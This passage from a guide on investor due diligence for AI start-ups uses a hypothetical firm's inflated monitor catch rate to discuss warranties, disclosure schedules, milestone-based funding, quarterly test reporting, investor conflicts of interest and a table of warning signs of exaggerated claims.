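> The company has given the investors a list of every test of the monitor's miss rate or false-alarm rate since January 2025, including tests that it stopped or did not publish. The methods, data and results in that list are accurate and complete in all material respects. The company knows of no test result or customer incident that contradicts a figure in its pitch, except for the items in the disclosure schedule.

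The disclosure schedule lists exceptions to the founders' promises, which they attach so that they don't break those promises. It is probably the most valuable thing the investor gets out of the clause, because a founder who has to sign it will ask the engineers about the 14 late alarms. Suing afterwards is much less attractive. If an investor with 20% of the shares won $1 million from Wickergate, its real gain would be nearer $800,000 because it partly owns the company, and the company might be unable to pay.

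Investors can do their own checks without weakening the company's promise. They confirm in the same agreement that they have had a chance to question the managers, but NVCA adds that this does not limit their right to rely on the company's warranties.

The British trade body UK Private Capital added AI warranties to its model subscription agreement in February 2025, according to its *Model Documents for Early Stage Investments* (2025). An investor should check whether these warranties cover how well the product works. UK Private Capital considers its documents unsuitable for seed rounds, which usually use shorter forms.

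Investors can pay in stages instead of relying on a warranty. In October 2025, NVCA added terms for payment by time or milestone, which its *Model Legal Documents* lists among the latest changes. Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025) recommends objective, auditable milestones. The parties decide what happens after a near miss, and Mondaq's *Milestone Money NVCA Standardizes Tranched Financings* mentions part payment, an extension or renegotiation.

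Suppose Wickergate's investors pay $4 million now and $2 million once the monitor catches 95% in a test. The founders then have a financial incentive to count late alarms as catches. A better condition would be to release the $2 million when an outside tester delivers a full report, whatever the score. The investors would have an accurate number before the next round, and the founders would gain nothing by inflating it. Staging the payment also puts pressure on the research, because the $4 million lasts only 12 months at the company's current spending without sales.

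After the deal, investors normally receive regular accounts. They can ask the company to add a page that lists the results of every test in the quarter, the incidents customers reported, any correction to a published figure, and the safety spending. If the company changes its definition of a catch, it should report the figure under both definitions for a year, so that nobody mistakes the change for progress.

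### When investors gain from an inflated figure

Investors have a financial reason to question a company's claims before they invest, because finding a flaw can lower the price. If Wickergate's investors had found the true catch rate before investing and negotiated the valuation down from $30 million to $20 million, their $6 million would have bought 30% of the company instead of 20%.

Investors' incentives reverse after they pay, because they then benefit from a higher valuation. Suppose that in the next round new investors would value Wickergate at $60 million if they believed the 99%, and $40 million if they knew about the 84%. The early investors' 20% stake would be worth $12 million or $8 million, respectively. An early investor who read the test log the day after the deal and insisted on a correction would reduce the value of that stake by $4 million. A higher valuation also helps a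 venture fund attract investors to its next fund.

An investor who expects to hold shares for ten years does have good reason to want an accurate figure early. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so the early investors will probably still hold them when customers find out how well the monitor works. Nisli describes how this happened at Nate. A news report exposed the company's claims about automation in June 2022, its next funding round fell through, and it dissolved in January 2023, leaving investors with losses of tens of millions of dollars.

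Many funds expect most of their companies to fail and a few to cover the losses. For such a fund, a modest exaggeration that helps a company reach its next funding round can look like a risk worth taking. An investor who cares about AI safety may be no stricter, because they have a second reason to want the product to work.

Later investors should treat an early investor's praise as they would a founder's. They should ask what the early investor tested, ask to see it, and find out whether the early investor is selling any shares in this round. Investors who join a round behind a lead investor should not assume that the lead has checked either. Under NVCA's model agreement, each investor acknowledges that it is relying only on the company and its officers in deciding to invest, so the others will have little claim against a lead that didn't check.

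An early investor can reduce its conflict of interest by agreeing to the reporting terms before it invests, while it still wants to know whether the claim is true. Also sending the quarterly page to the mission director makes it harder to ignore.

### How often anyone checks

There is plenty of advice on checking AI claims but very little data on how many people follow it. OMB and the law firms do not count how many buyers run blind tests or how many investors call customers, and few buyers or investors publish what they checked.

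Many American start-ups raise their first money on a "safe", a short standard agreement that gives the investor a right to shares later. Y Combinator's *Download the Safe* reports that almost all of the start-ups in its programme have used one since 2013. The company's promises in a safe are mostly about its legal standing. Law Insider's *SAFE Agreement from Y Combinator* quotes one about intellectual property, which is limited to what the company knows. The safe contains no promise that the product works, so an investor who signs it unchanged gets no written assurance about the miss rate.

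That describes the paperwork, and a careful fund may check thoroughly without writing any of it down. Still, checking seems to have failed in the court cases over Joonko, which raised about $27 million according to Rhinesmith and colleagues, and Nate, which raised more. If the allegations are right, a few hundred unannounced purchases would have exposed Nate's figure. But people only hear about the cases where checking failed, so these two can't show how often it succeeds. The health start-up studies found almost no link between public evidence and funding, which fits the idea that many investors don't ask for test results or don't care what they show.

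Federal agencies are the only large group of buyers required to test AI products. The requirement applies only where testing is practicable, and it excludes common products with AI built in, such as word processors. Agencies don't have to publish the results, so outsiders can't yet tell how many of them test.

### Warning signs

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so the last column gives a way to find out.

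| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A percentage with no number of cases | Somebody shortened the web page | The counts, which an honest company can send the same day |
| Every test in the log went well | The company logs only final tests | The model supplier's bills for the same months |
| The website figure changed without a note | A new release | Test records for both figures |
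| The miss rate and false-alarm rate come from different settings | Two teams measured them | One run that measures both |
| Demonstrations only by appointment, on the company's machines | Security rules | The visitor's own cases, at an hour the visitor picks |
| More people behind the scenes each time usage grows | Customer support | A sudden load of 500 cases |
| Every reference is a shareholder, a friend or on a discount | First customers often are | Five names picked at random from the full list |
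| The founder forwards bank statements and won't involve the bank | Habit | A statement straight from the bank |
| The seller refuses any refund tied to a test | A cautious lawyer | A smaller refund, or a month-to-month contract |
| The licence bans sharing test results | Old standard wording | Deleting the ban |
| The head of research has left, or didn't sign the spending report | A better job | A call to her |
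| An early investor vouches for the figure while selling shares | The fund is closing | The investor's own test records |
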